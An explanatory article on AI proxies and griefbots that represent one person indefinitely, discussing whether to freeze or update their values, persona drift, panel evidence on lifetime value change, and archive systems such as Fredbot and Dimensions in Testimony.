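# Frozen or updated values in AI systems that represent one person indefinitely

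## What it means to freeze or update a person's values

A proxy is an AI system that speaks or acts for one particular person, its representee. The best-known proxies are griefbots, which are chatbots or avatars that imitate a dead person, usually for the bereaved, but a proxy can also answer a living person's email or advise the trustees of a family fund. Developers make a proxy from a record of the representee, such as letters, text messages, interviews and questionnaires. The record closes when the representee dies, loses the capacity to decide or stops adding to it. The date this happens is the cutoff date, after which the proxy receives no new evidence from the representee.

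The world keeps changing after the cutoff date, and the person represented would probably have changed with it. This matters little for a proxy that runs for a month, but the makers of one that runs for decades have to choose whether it keeps the values the person had at the cutoff or updates them as the person plausibly would have.

The choice matters most when a proxy does more than talk. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) ask whether a dead person's AI agent should help manage a trust or charitable fund, and whether anyone should consult such an agent about end-of-life care when the person it represents is alive but incapacitated. They also worry about an economy in which many such agents stay "anchored to ideas or values from the past". This resembles, on a smaller scale, what writers on the long-term future call value lock-in, where particular values stay in force for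 a very long time and resist revision.

### Facts, evidence, judgments and values

"Updating" a proxy can mean four different things. The proxy can learn new facts about the world, such as a bank's failure or a grandchild's marriage. It can receive new evidence about the representee, for example when a relative finds a box of letters. Its judgments on particular questions can change, such as whether to sell or keep the house. Its underlying values can also change, meaning the things it treats as mattering for their own sake and how much weight it gives each one relative to the others.

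Users mostly see judgments, and judgments are poor evidence about the values underneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a small example. Someone who believes that fluoride prevents cavities prefers fluoride toothpaste. If she stops believing it, she may well drop the preference, though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this kind of change a formal model in 1977. Every complete way the world might be, w, gets a score u(w) for how good the person finds it. An option X is then worth the average score of the worlds in which X is true, with the more probable worlds counting for more:

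U(X) = Σ P(w | X) × u(w)

Learning something changes the probabilities P. The scores u stay as they were, and the ranking of the options can still turn over.

In these terms a proxy's facts sit in P and its values in u. Evidence about the representee bears on something else, because nobody can read u off a person. A proxy contains only an estimate of it, and old letters can improve the estimate years after the woman who wrote them died and her values stopped moving. (Strictly, adding the letters reopens the record and moves the cutoff date.)

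Another difficulty is that people seldom write down their values. They write instructions such as "buy fluoride toothpaste", which rest on a judgment about how to keep their teeth healthy. A developer who stores that instruction as a rule freezes the judgment. If the science changes, the rule may no longer protect the person's teeth, and serving the same value can require a new judgment.

Facts and values are also harder to separate in a life than in a formula. A bereavement is news, and it may change what a person cares about as well as what she should do about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors hold that all preference change is superficial and that the underlying preferences stay the same. If they were right, freezing u would lose nothing. The encyclopedia gives several arguments against this view, including the experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures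 and the sudden "transformative" changes that some adults go through. These arguments seem strong enough to show that the frozen proxy is odd, since it can take in thirty years of news without its values ever changing in the way that news sometimes changes a person's.

### Static and evolving proxies

The most widely used description of this choice comes from Morris, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, and Brubaker, who studies technology and death at the University of Colorado Boulder. They write about "generative ghosts", AI agents that represent a dead person, produce new material in character and may also carry out tasks. One of the seven dimensions they use to classify possible ghosts is "cutoff date", the design choice between a static ghost and an evolving one. A static ghost develops no new interests, skills or other characteristics after the person's death, while an evolving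 ghost does and may become very different from the person it was based on.

Their example is a parent who commissions a proxy of a dead child. In the static design, the proxy keeps a young child's diction and maturity forever. In the evolving design, it might "age", in real time or on some other schedule. Both designs are uncomfortable. With the static one, a parent of seventy would still be talking to a six-year-old. The evolving one lacks evidence more severely than it may seem to, because a six-year-old leaves almost nothing from which to infer an adult's politics or faith. Nearly everything in the adult proxy would have to come from general patterns the model has learned about how children turn out, or from the parents' hopes.

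Morris and Brubaker use "evolving" for more than simulated aging. A ghost can also evolve because someone finds more data about the deceased. Separately, its information about the world, such as news, an election or a family wedding, can stay fixed or keep being updated. A ghost with a static character can therefore still learn about current events. In one of their examples, an Orthodox Jew debates with the ghosts of long-dead Talmudic scholars whether the dietary laws permit lab-grown pork, so the ghosts apply old commitments to a new food. But the scheme has no separate entry for values, which fall under "other characteristics", and "evolving" covers both a proxy designed to mature and one that has only received more data about the person. Describing what happens to values in particular requires a finer division.

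### Four policies, and drift

Under a quoting policy, the proxy gives only what the representee said or wrote. For example, Fredbot, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made from the papers of his dead father Fred, answers the family's questions with exact quotations. Such a proxy forms no new judgments, so it can err only by choosing the wrong passage.

A fixed-values policy lets the proxy learn new facts but has it judge them by the values held at the cutoff date. In Jeffrey's notation, P moves and u does not. An extrapolating policy moves u as well, following an estimate of how the representee's values would have changed. (That estimate may be a forecast of what she would in fact have come to think, or an idealization of what she would have thought on better reflection.)

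A tracking policy needs a living representee, who keeps supplying evidence and can correct the proxy when it goes wrong. It can still freeze a person's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to her future ones, and so may hold her to values she was about to leave behind. Faster updating helps in part, but no rate of updating can replace the evidence that stops when the person dies. Morris and Brubaker expect many ghosts to begin as "generative clones" that work for a living person and become ghosts at that person's death. A tracking proxy must then switch to one of the other policies, whether or not anyone planned it.

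The policies also differ in what counts as a good answer. Fidelity is how closely a proxy's answers match those the representee gave or would have given, but "would have given" is ambiguous. It can mean the answer she would have given at the cutoff date had someone told her the later facts, or the answer she would have given today had she lived. Fixed-values proxies are meant to give the first answer and extrapolating proxies the second, so a single test cannot score both.

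Drift is any change in a proxy's values that its policy does not allow, so the same movement in u can be drift in one proxy and correct operation in another. Language models often drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suspected cause is that the opening instructions carry less weight as later text accumulates. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models losing an assigned character return to their default behavior, and do so sooner in conversations about tasks than in conversations about the character. A proxy that drifted this way would look like a competent, agreeable assistant using the dead person's name. A proxy that manages money might drift sooner because it spends its time on tasks.

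Measured drift can be low even when values have changed. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated personas value profiles from the World Values Survey, had them talk to each other, and counted a persona as drifting if its position over the whole history differed from its position in its first two conversations. Under the stricter scoring, 1.9% drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with the small model Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the share of personas with moderate positions on both of the survey's dimensions fell from 19.8% at the start to 13.0% with GPT-4o and 6.6% with Gemma. The definition of drift partly explains the gap, since it counts a persona as stable if it had already left its assigned profile by the second conversation. These results come from simulated conversations, and no language-model proxy has existed long enough to show what would happen over thirty years.

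Over decades, someone will replace the underlying model, and this may be a more important source of drift. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design for an agent that spends a dead person's money, separates three layers: a signed "core will" that becomes unchangeable at death, a memory that keeps growing, and a language model that interprets both and can be upgraded. Hu and Long list model drift against an unamendable will among their unsolved problems. Each new model can interpret the will a little differently even though its wording stays the same.

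### An invented case: the family fund in 2056

The following case and its numbers are made up. In 2026 Wilma, aged 68, records a set of interviews for a proxy that will advise the trustees of her family's fund. She says repeatedly that she wants everyone in the family to live in their own home and run their own affairs for as long as they can, and that a person's private memories are nobody else's business. Wilma dies in 2041. In 2049 hospitals start to offer a memory implant for people with dementia, a device that did not exist in her lifetime. By 2056 her son Anton, who is 70, needs one, and the trustees ask the proxy whether the fund should pay.

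Suppose the developers infer from the interviews that Wilma values Anton's regained independence at +10 and the exposure of his memories to outsiders at −30. If p is the chance of exposure, paying for the implant is worth 10 − 30p, and not paying is worth 0. The 2049 implant sends its recordings to the manufacturer, which makes p about 0.5. Paying is then worth −5, so a fixed-values proxy advises the trustees not to pay. The 2056 implant keeps all recordings in a sealed unit inside the skull, which lowers p to 0.1. Paying is now worth +7, so the same proxy advises them to pay. The new design reversed the advice without any change to Wilma's weights of 10 and 30.

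An extrapolating proxy might notice that Wilma guarded her privacy less at 68 than her diaries show she did in her forties, and project that the weight on exposure will fall to 15 by 2056. It would then pay for either device. If it had projected a rise to 120 instead, it would have refused both.

A tracking proxy would have kept updating to match Wilma's values until she died in 2041. Suppose that after a stroke in 2038 she told it that she now minded strangers reading her diary much less than she minded leaving her house, and the weight fell to 18. In 2056 it can't ask her. If its developers arranged for fixed values to take over at her death, it uses her values from 2041 rather than those from 2026. The quoting proxy has no passage about implants. It can play the passages about living at home and about private memories and leave the trustees to weigh them, though the order may matter.

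| Policy | 2049 implant (p = 0.5) | 2056 implant (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | Two recorded passages, no verdict | The same two passages |
| Fixed-values (values of 2026) | −5, refuse | +7, pay |
| Extrapolating (exposure weighted at 15) | +2.5, pay | +8.5, pay |
| Tracking to 2041, then fixed values | +1, pay | +8.2, pay |

Three of the four proxies give the same answer about the device Anton wants, so the trustees could not tell from that answer which policy they had. They would have to ask about the older implant, and even that might not be enough. If the fixed-values proxy got a new underlying model in 2053 that treated data sharing as an ordinary part of life, and in effect weighed exposure at 15, its answers would match the extrapolating row exactly. The change would still be drift, because the new weight would come from a supplier's upgrade and not from anything about Wilma.

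### Four questions

Understanding an arrangement of this kind, whether software or lawyers carry it out, requires knowing what it holds fixed, where changes come from, who may authorize them, and how anyone would notice an error.

Every policy holds something fixed. The quoting proxy keeps the words fixed, and the fixed-values proxy keeps the weights fixed. Even the extrapolating proxy uses a fixed rule to estimate change, and a developer chose that rule.

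A proxy can change in response to the news, the representee, or the people who use it. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users of griefbots in China. One woman corrected her father's bot with the words "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She also said that she would gradually forget his stern and stubborn side, because she did not want her father to become like that. Her corrections draw on what she knows of her father, but they may also be making the bot milder than he was.

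Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Beloved Afterlives* that the representee's consent, the usual basis for a proxy's authority, settles authority only at the moment of creation, while the proxy may later change models or pass to relatives. They audited the public pages of 93 products, including memorial chatbots, pet memorials and tools for copying a living person's voice or personality. Of these, 82 gave little information about consent or authority, and 82 gave little about how to object. Some providers may have private controls, but relatives who disagree with the proxy's new opinions cannot see them either. Hu and Long imagine letting no relative, court or company alter the agent. They concede that this would give up a long-standing practice in which trustees and judges adapt dead people's instructions to the circumstances of the living.

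Noticing an error is probably the hardest of the four. The people closest to the representee are the natural checkers, but they seem to care more about whether a reply feels right than whether it is correct. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found this among 16 bereaved people who chatted with GPT-4 versions of someone they had lost. One man's bot had his stepfather's background right, but a single greeting that the stepfather would never have used spoiled it for good. Relatives like him will catch a wrong word at once, but they could miss for years that a proxy with a familiar voice gives privacy the wrong weight. Wilma's trustees can at least hold back some of the questions she answered in 2026 and see whether the proxy gets them right, but they can't do this for memory implants because she left no answer about them.

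## How much people's values change over a lifetime

A fixed-values proxy goes wrong about as fast as the person it represents would have changed. Nobody can observe this for someone who has died, but researchers can observe it in the living by putting the same questions to the same people for years. They call such a survey a panel and each round of questions a wave. The next wave shows whether the earlier answers still hold, and a dead person's proxy has no such check. (Authority isn't an issue here, since people need nobody's permission to change their minds.)

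Most adults' values change slowly, and much of the change they seem to report is noise. But slow change adds up over decades, and a copy of someone's values frozen at age 16 would probably represent that person far worse than one frozen at 60.

### Rank, average and noise

Suppose the members of a school class rate the importance of security at age 20 and again at 60. Rank-order stability is the correlation between their relative standing at the two ages. It is 1 if their order is the same both times, and 0 if the order at 20 doesn't help predict the order at 60. Mean-level change is the change in the class average, which researchers usually express in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far people typically are from the average.

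A group of people can have perfect rank-order stability even if their values change a great deal. If they all came to value security more by the same amount, their ranking on that value would stay the same, but an AI frozen with one person's values at 20 would misrepresent that person at 60.

Measurement error, such as misreading a question, ticking the wrong box or answering in an unusual mood, makes people's values look more changeable than they are. Suppose answers given a week apart correlate at only 0.7, although nobody's values changed. That 0.7 is the questionnaire's reliability. If the same people's answers correlate at 0.56 after ten years, the best estimate of their values' real stability is 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8.

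### Settled dispositions and active updating

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models to examine whether changes in adults' survey answers last. Under "active updating", a person adjusts her last answer to whatever has happened since, and the new answer becomes the next starting point. Under "settled dispositions", she has a fixed baseline that she acquired before the survey began, usually early in life, and events can move her answers away from it only temporarily.

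Two waves can't separate these models, but three can. Suppose that Wilma, the invented founder of the family fund, rates the importance of privacy at 6 out of 7 in 2026 and at 4 in 2028. Active updating predicts a 4 in 2030, because her 2026 answer has no further bearing. Settled dispositions predict a 5, because both answers are equally good clues to her baseline. With y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the three answers:

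Active updating: E(y₃) = y₂

Settled dispositions: E(y₃) = (y₁ + y₂) / 2

Kiley and Vaisey combine the two in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and the closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of updating.

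They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which followed three groups for four years each between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40%, and on most of the others φ was only slightly above 0.5. One question was whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all these changes were temporary, about half, or 129 people, should have repeated the new answer in the third wave, but 147 did. The evidence for lasting change is therefore about 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, and φ was higher for this question than for three quarters of the others.

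If Wilma's dispositions are settled, a developer who builds her proxy from interviews in 2026 and 2028 should average her answers. Using only the later interview would discard half the evidence and could record a passing mood as a permanent value.

On some questions, how much people update depends on their age. For political ideology, trust in other people, and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, the evidence of updating disappeared above age 30. On eight other questions, older people updated more than younger people. One was whether aging parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about seriously until it concerns them. So a record someone makes at 35 may be good evidence of her politics at 75 but poor evidence of what she will want for her family by then.

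Some of the strongest updating had little to do with values. Confidence in the executive branch of the US government had the highest φ of all, but the estimate was high only in the panel where the president changed between the first two waves. People were answering the same question about a different administration. A proxy with fixed values could also change its answer if it had access to current news.

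Gay rights are a better example of people changing their minds. All six questions about them showed updating, during a period when many political leaders were coming out in favor of same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalizing marijuana also moved a lot in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that shift mainly to generational replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. They think much cultural change happens this way. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. A proxy with no natural end isn't replaced in this way, which becomes a bigger problem once there are many such proxies.

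In their method, φ doesn't reflect a shift of the whole population in one direction, because the constant α absorbs it. This limitation matters for frozen copies. Measurement error also pulls φ toward 0.5, so failing to detect updating doesn't establish that nobody updated.

The same two researchers found even less updating with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021). They treated each question in each panel as a separate case, 536 in all, and compared how well the two models fit all three waves, whereas the earlier method had only predicted the last one. The settled dispositions model fit better in 71% of cases and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fit better in every panel for only three questions, on reading a newspaper, going to a bar,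 and having a gun at home, which are habits and possessions. Vaisey and Kiley point out that a settled opinion can still vary from one interview to the next, and they stress that four years without lasting change does not show that an opinion is incapable of it.

### What longer panels add

Four years is short compared with the decades a proxy might run. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like. Its model gives each person their own starting level and constant rate of change. Lersch found strong support for lasting change throughout adulthood, but this change was small compared with the stable differences between people.

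Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two sides mostly agree about the facts. Lersch's model did better on 297 of his 428 questions and the settled dispositions model did better on 112, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Individuals may have changed more than this, since increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues think the useful question is how much people change, because a study with enough people and years of data will nearly always find some change.

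Their own measure divides the lasting variation in the answers into two parts. V(D) is the variation that comes from stable differences between people, and V(C) is the variation that comes from people changing during the panel. The share due to change is

ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

Across 609 questions from seven panels, the median ω was about 9% and the highest was 26%. Questions about religious identification and gender roles had some of the lowest ω, while those about life satisfaction and confidence in particular leaders had some of the highest. On more than 80% of the American questions, change made up a smaller share among college graduates than among other people.

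A share of 9% is compatible with a large error in a frozen copy. Suppose everyone in a panel moved steadily by one SD between the first wave and the last, half of them up and half of them down. This movement has a variance of 1/12 around each person's midpoint, so ω would be (1/12) / (1/12 + 1), or about 8%, but a copy frozen at the first wave would be off by one SD at the last. The fitted lines also pick up some noise, which makes ω too high, so the real movement was probably smaller than in this example.

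The slow change is better established than its cause. Lersch attributes it to new roles and surroundings, such as parenthood or retirement, but did not measure those triggers directly. Keskintürk (2024) tested six family and work transitions in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* and found that none had a substantive effect on people's politics. Other kinds of attitude may respond more to such transitions. So far, little evidence supports having an extrapolating proxy shift its politics because the representee would have become a grandmother.

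### Studies of values proper

Most of these survey questions are about attitudes and habits, which are closer to what the previous section called judgments. Psychologists who study values directly mostly use Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes security, tradition, achievement, benevolence (caring for people close to you) and self-direction (thinking and choosing for yourself). They ask people how important each value is to them and how it ranks against the others.

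Young adults' values are already fairly stable by this measure. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) questioned 270 people three times, at four-year intervals, between the ages of 20 and 28. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. The group also changed on average, with power and the more conservative values, such as security and tradition, becoming more important and achievement becoming less important.

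The best evidence across all adult ages comes from a Dutch study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven waves from 2008 to 2020. Average rank-order stability was 0.44 over the whole 12 years, but only 0.53 even between neighboring waves, which were one to three years apart. It was almost the same for a gap of one year (0.532) as for a gap of three (0.525). If real change caused most of the disagreement between waves, there should have been clearly more disagreement after three years than after one, so most of it is probably noise.

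Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, who were about 21 at the start. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) studied two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years and found that values kept changing until about age 40. The participants were in their forties or early fifties when the panels ended, so this doesn't establish that change stops at that age.

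Older Dutch generations cared less about pleasure than younger ones, but its importance did not change within any generation over the 12 years studied. The difference was between people born at different times, so a proxy that extrapolated a millennial's values toward those of today's eighty-year-olds would get the importance of pleasure wrong.

The largest recent study, *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025), can't separate age from generation either, because it measured each person only once. It compared the values of 80,814 people of different ages who took an online quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters. It found that broad categories hide opposite trends. Within conformity, for example, older people cared more about respect but less about behaving properly (Setionago, 2026, *How your personal values change as you age*). Four broad categories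 explained about 4% of the variation in people's ages, and 20 specific items explained about 12%, so age and values are only loosely connected even at the finest level. The fact that a representee would now be 80 is therefore a weak basis for her proxy to change her values.

### Fifty years of personality

No panel study has followed people's values for as long as an AI proxy might run. The nearest comparison is from research on personality traits, which are habitual ways of thinking, feeling and behaving. These can differ from a person's values, the things they consider important. For example, an untidy person can value order.

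*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues) compared how 1,795 Americans described their personalities in high school in 1960 and again 50 years later. Rank-order stability was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Traits shifted by half a standard deviation on average, generally toward greater maturity. Depending on the trait, 20% to 60% of people changed by more than measurement error could explain.

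The starting age probably explains much of this. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin, with a median age of 38 at the start, and found stabilities of 0.66 to 0.80 over 12 years. The time between measurements also matters, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of age.

*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed 174 Scots over an even longer period. Their teachers had rated them at about 14. At 77 they rated themselves, and someone who knew them well also rated them. None of the six characteristics rated showed a significant correlation between the two ages. Damian and colleagues suspect this is partly because the raters changed. The same problem would arise if someone judged a proxy made from a man's own diaries by asking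 his children whether it sounded right.

### The error of a copy frozen for decades

A stability coefficient can be turned into an expected error. Give every value a scale on which the population has an average of 0 and an SD of 1, both at the cutoff date and later. A frozen copy keeps the old score while the person moves. If r is the true rank-order stability and m is the mean-level change, the typical error (the root mean square) is

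error = √(2(1 − r) + m²)

If we treat the 0.53 correlation between neighboring waves in the Dutch data as the questionnaire's reliability, true stability over 12 years is 0.441 / 0.533 = 0.83. If the average doesn't change, values frozen at the start would have an error of √(2 × 0.17), or about 0.59 SD, after 12 years. Copying a random stranger's values would give an error of √2, or 1.41 SD.

The estimate for 36 years depends on whether change compounds. If people have a settled core, stability might stay near 0.83, and the copy would get no worse. If change compounds, so that every 12 years multiplies stability by 0.83 again, stability falls to 0.83³, or about 0.57, and the error rises to 0.93 SD. For each stability, the last column of the table shows the chance that the copy puts someone on the wrong side of the average, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. For instance, the copy might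 treat a person who now cares less than most people about security as one who cares more.

| Copy | True stability | Typical error | Wrong side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adult's values, 12 years | 0.83 | 0.59 SD | 19% |
| The same, 36 years, settled core | 0.83 | 0.59 SD | 19% |
| The same, 36 years, change compounds | 0.57 | 0.93 SD | 31% |
| American 16-year-old's traits, 50 years | 0.31 | 1.28 SD | 40% |
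| A random stranger | 0 | 1.41 SD | 50% |

The row for 16-year-olds uses the corrected stability from Damian and colleagues and includes the half-SD shift in the average. These figures are rough. If some of the disagreement between neighboring Dutch waves was real change, true stability was lower and the errors shown are too small. The errors also leave out any mistakes the developers made about the person's values at the cutoff date.

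An extrapolating proxy can do somewhat better than a frozen one. With no evidence beyond the old score and the value of r, the best forecast is r times the old score, which is closer to the average. In the compounding case, this reduces the error from 0.93 to 0.82 SD, but it also moves every one of the representee's values 43% of the way to the average. The proxy would represent an unusual woman as much more ordinary, even if nothing about her suggested she would change that way.

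### How well people foresee their own change

A developer could also ask the representee, before the cutoff date, how she expects to change, but she may underestimate how much she will. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion," in which people report that they have changed a good deal in the past ten years but expect to change much less in the next ten.

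Later researchers have disputed how general this is and whether it is an illusion at all. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies with British and Chinese participants. The British participants expected less change in their personality and basic values than they remembered over an equally long past, while the Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. The paper attributes the difference to British participants feeling further away from their past selves, a distance that people seem to treat as a sign of change. If so, part of the gap may come from people exaggerating how much they changed in the past, and their forecasts may be less wrong than the comparison implies.

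*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* offers another explanation, which is that people may judge how they have changed and will change by what they believe about normal aging. Adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years and expected neither trait to change in the next ten. This roughly matches earlier findings on how the two traits develop on average.

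But those beliefs can be wrong. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared 887 Americans' estimates of how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90 with data from eight panels covering 166,971 people. Participants rated extraversion as the most stable characteristic, but in the panels it fell by 0.78 SD, the largest net change among the five main personality traits. The importance of religion, which is closer to a value, rose by 0.35 SD and changed less in total than any other characteristic measured on a continuous scale. Participants were asked about people in general, so the study doesn't test whether individuals misjudge how much they themselves will change.

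A representee's forecast of her own future values is some evidence of what they will be, but it is weak evidence for an extrapolating proxy to rely on. Its unreliability also complicates consent to a fixed-values policy. A woman who chooses such a policy because she is sure her values will never change may be wrong, and she may not be agreeing to keep her present values in place of the ones she would have held later.

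### Beyond the reach of surveys

Panel studies can follow people only until they die. The trajectories that Wright and colleagues report run to age 90, but a proxy made from someone who dies at 80 could easily still be running when that person would have been 130. Nobody knows how a person's values would change over another 50 years. Change slows with age in most of these studies, which suggests that the values might hardly change. But the participants lived through only a few decades of social change, and the shift in opinion on gay rights shows that adults can change their views when public debate changes.

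Surveys are also poor at detecting rare conversions, such as a loss of faith or a break with a lifelong political cause. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most questions less than 1% of people make a lasting change in any two years. If the rate were exactly 1% and different people changed each time, 20% would have changed after 40 years. An average error of half an SD can therefore be misleading for a single representee, because most people like her might hardly have changed, while a few would hold values that could not have been predicted from their records.

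These methods make it hard to detect people whose values change sharply. Lersch models change as a straight line, so a sudden conversion looks gradual, and people whose lives are in upheaval may be the most likely to stop answering surveys. The 1,599 people in the Dutch study were the 24% of the original respondents who completed all seven waves, and they were older and slightly better educated than the full group. Even among them, at least one person's ranking of the nine values almost exactly reversed between 2008 and 2020, with a correlation of −0.97. That person's values may have changed, or they may have misread the scale, and two sets of answers are not enough to tell which.

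## Archives that answer only in the person's recorded words

Answering only in a person's recorded words is the strictest way to freeze their values, and developers have built systems that do this for both private and public use. Fredbot serves the Kurzweil family, and Dimensions in Testimony lets museum visitors ask questions of filmed Holocaust survivors. In both systems, a program selects the recorded words that answer each question, and most of the difficulties come from that selection.

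### Fredbot

Fred Kurzweil, a Viennese conductor and pianist who escaped the Nazis, died in 1970, when his son Ray was 22. He left a storage unit full of boxes. Michigan Public's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023) recounts how the family digitized thousands of his lecture notes, love letters, job applications and other papers, which Ray's daughter Amy, a cartoonist, helped transcribe. A user types a question into a web page, and a program searches the archive and returns lines that seem relevant.

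Fredbot isn't public, so outsiders can't check how often it picks a poor passage or what it does when no passage fits. Ray has said its answers resemble what his father would have said, but he is judging from memory, and he started the project 46 years after his father died.

Amy's account in The Rumpus' *AI as Memoir* (2024) is more cautious. She helped build the archive but had no direct access to the bot, and she doesn't know exactly how the engineers used her work. She calls Fredbot a memoir with several authors, including Fred, herself, her father and many Google engineers. That seems right even though all the words are Fred's, since other people collected the papers and decided how the program would search them. The papers also give only a partial view of Fred, who was shy and expressed himself most fully through music, which the bot doesn't include.

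### How Dimensions in Testimony picks a clip

Dimensions in Testimony belongs to the USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of survivor and witness testimony at the University of Southern California. According to the foundation, each interviewee answers about 1,000 questions in front of a ring of cameras, and each answer becomes a separate video clip.

The first interviewee was Pinchas Gutter, a Polish-born Holocaust survivor who lives in Toronto. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) describes how his interviewers chose their questions. Experts listed 99 common questions, and the audience at a commemoration in New Jersey wrote down another 746. Five days of filming produced 1,420 clips. Human operators, usually out of sight, then played these clips to about 120 people who could ask whatever they liked. The clips directly answered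 at least 58% of what people said, and Gutter returned to the studio to fill the most important gaps.

Traum, Georgila and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*, report that the enlarged collection could answer over 95% of the intended audience's questions. They also describe the program that replaced the human operators. It works as follows:

1. A speech recognizer turns the visitor's question into text.
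2. A classifier scores the clips for how well they fit the question. It learned to do this from nearly 7,000 earlier questions that people had linked to suitable clips.
3. If the best clip scores above a threshold, the program plays it. (If it played that clip within the last four turns and another clip also passes, it plays the other one.)
4. If no clip passes, the program plays a filler.

The program plays the fillers in a fixed order. The first is a request for the visitor to repeat the question. If the program keeps failing, it plays a clip of Gutter saying that he doesn't know, then one of him saying that he can't answer, then one of him suggesting another topic. On the fifth failure, it plays a story.

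Gutter rarely said fillers such as "I don't know" unprompted, so interviewers asked him to repeat himself or asked him questions with instructions not to answer directly. A visitor who hears "I don't know" may think Gutter didn't know the answer, when the program has only failed to find a clip.

### How often it goes wrong

Traum and colleagues tested the program on 400 real questions. With Google's speech recognizer and a threshold that sent 20% of the questions to fillers, 64% got a suitable clip and 16% an unsuitable one. A stricter threshold sent 30% to fillers, which cut suitable clips to just under 60% and unsuitable ones to about 11%. The developers therefore gave up roughly one suitable clip for each unsuitable one they avoided.

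The test included only questions that had a good clip, so it didn't measure how often the program plays an irrelevant clip instead of reporting that it has no answer. Questions without a good clip will become more common as the recordings age. The figures are also more than ten years old. Current language models would probably match questions to clips much better, but they can't help when the person never recorded a relevant answer.

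Some of the failures began with the speech recognizer, which was worst at the names that matter most here. Google's recognizer transcribed "where is Lodz" as "where is lunch" and the name of the Majdanek camp as "my dannic".

Other failures come from how people phrase their questions. Cayo Gamber watched 20 people question the recording of Renée Firestone, an Auschwitz survivor, at a Los Angeles museum (*Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, 2025). Two-part questions often got no response. One visitor asked whether Firestone had anyone else to support her in the camps when she was without her sister Klara, and the system could not answer. "Where did you grow up?" brought up a long story about a happy childhood, with the name of the town near the end. A loosely matched answer can still be a good one. A question about moving to America led to a story about how Firestone borrowed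 another woman's healthy baby to get her own coughing daughter through an immigration check.

In larger galleries, museum guides rephrase visitors' questions into forms the system handles well. This probably prevents many mismatches between question and answer, but it also gives the guide some control over which answer the audience hears.

### Keeping the record genuine and usable

Archivists have long worked to keep records trustworthy after everyone involved in making them has died. They document a record's provenance, meaning who made it, why, and who has held it since. A record is authentic if it is what its keepers say it is. Fixity is narrower and means that a digital file has not changed. To check it, an archivist computes a short code from the file, called a checksum, and computes it again years later. If even one bit of the file has changed, the two codes will almost certainly differ.

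Fixity without provenance proves little, since a forged letter scanned yesterday would pass every later check. Provenance can also help authenticate a record whose original no longer exists. In 1946 the psychologist David Boder took a wire recorder and 200 spools of steel wire to Europe and interviewed survivors of the camps. Gamber recounts that nobody now knows where the original spools are. The Library of Congress transferred copies to tape, but eleven spools seem to be missing from its set. In 2007 a set of recordings long presumed lost turned up by chance in the basement of Boder's old university. Yale's Fortunoff archive kept its original videotapes for authenticity, but the copies researchers used wore out after about 15 years, and the archive had to transfer some 8,000 hours of recordings.

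An interactive archive has to preserve software as well as recordings. Archivists can migrate the archive, converting its content or rewriting its program for current machines, or they can use emulation, running the old program on a new computer that imitates the old one. Migration usually suits a video clip, although the converted file has a new checksum and the archivist must document the change. Migration is riskier for the program that selects clips, because a rewritten classifier may answer the same question with a different clip, while emulation would preserve the original choices, including the mistakes.

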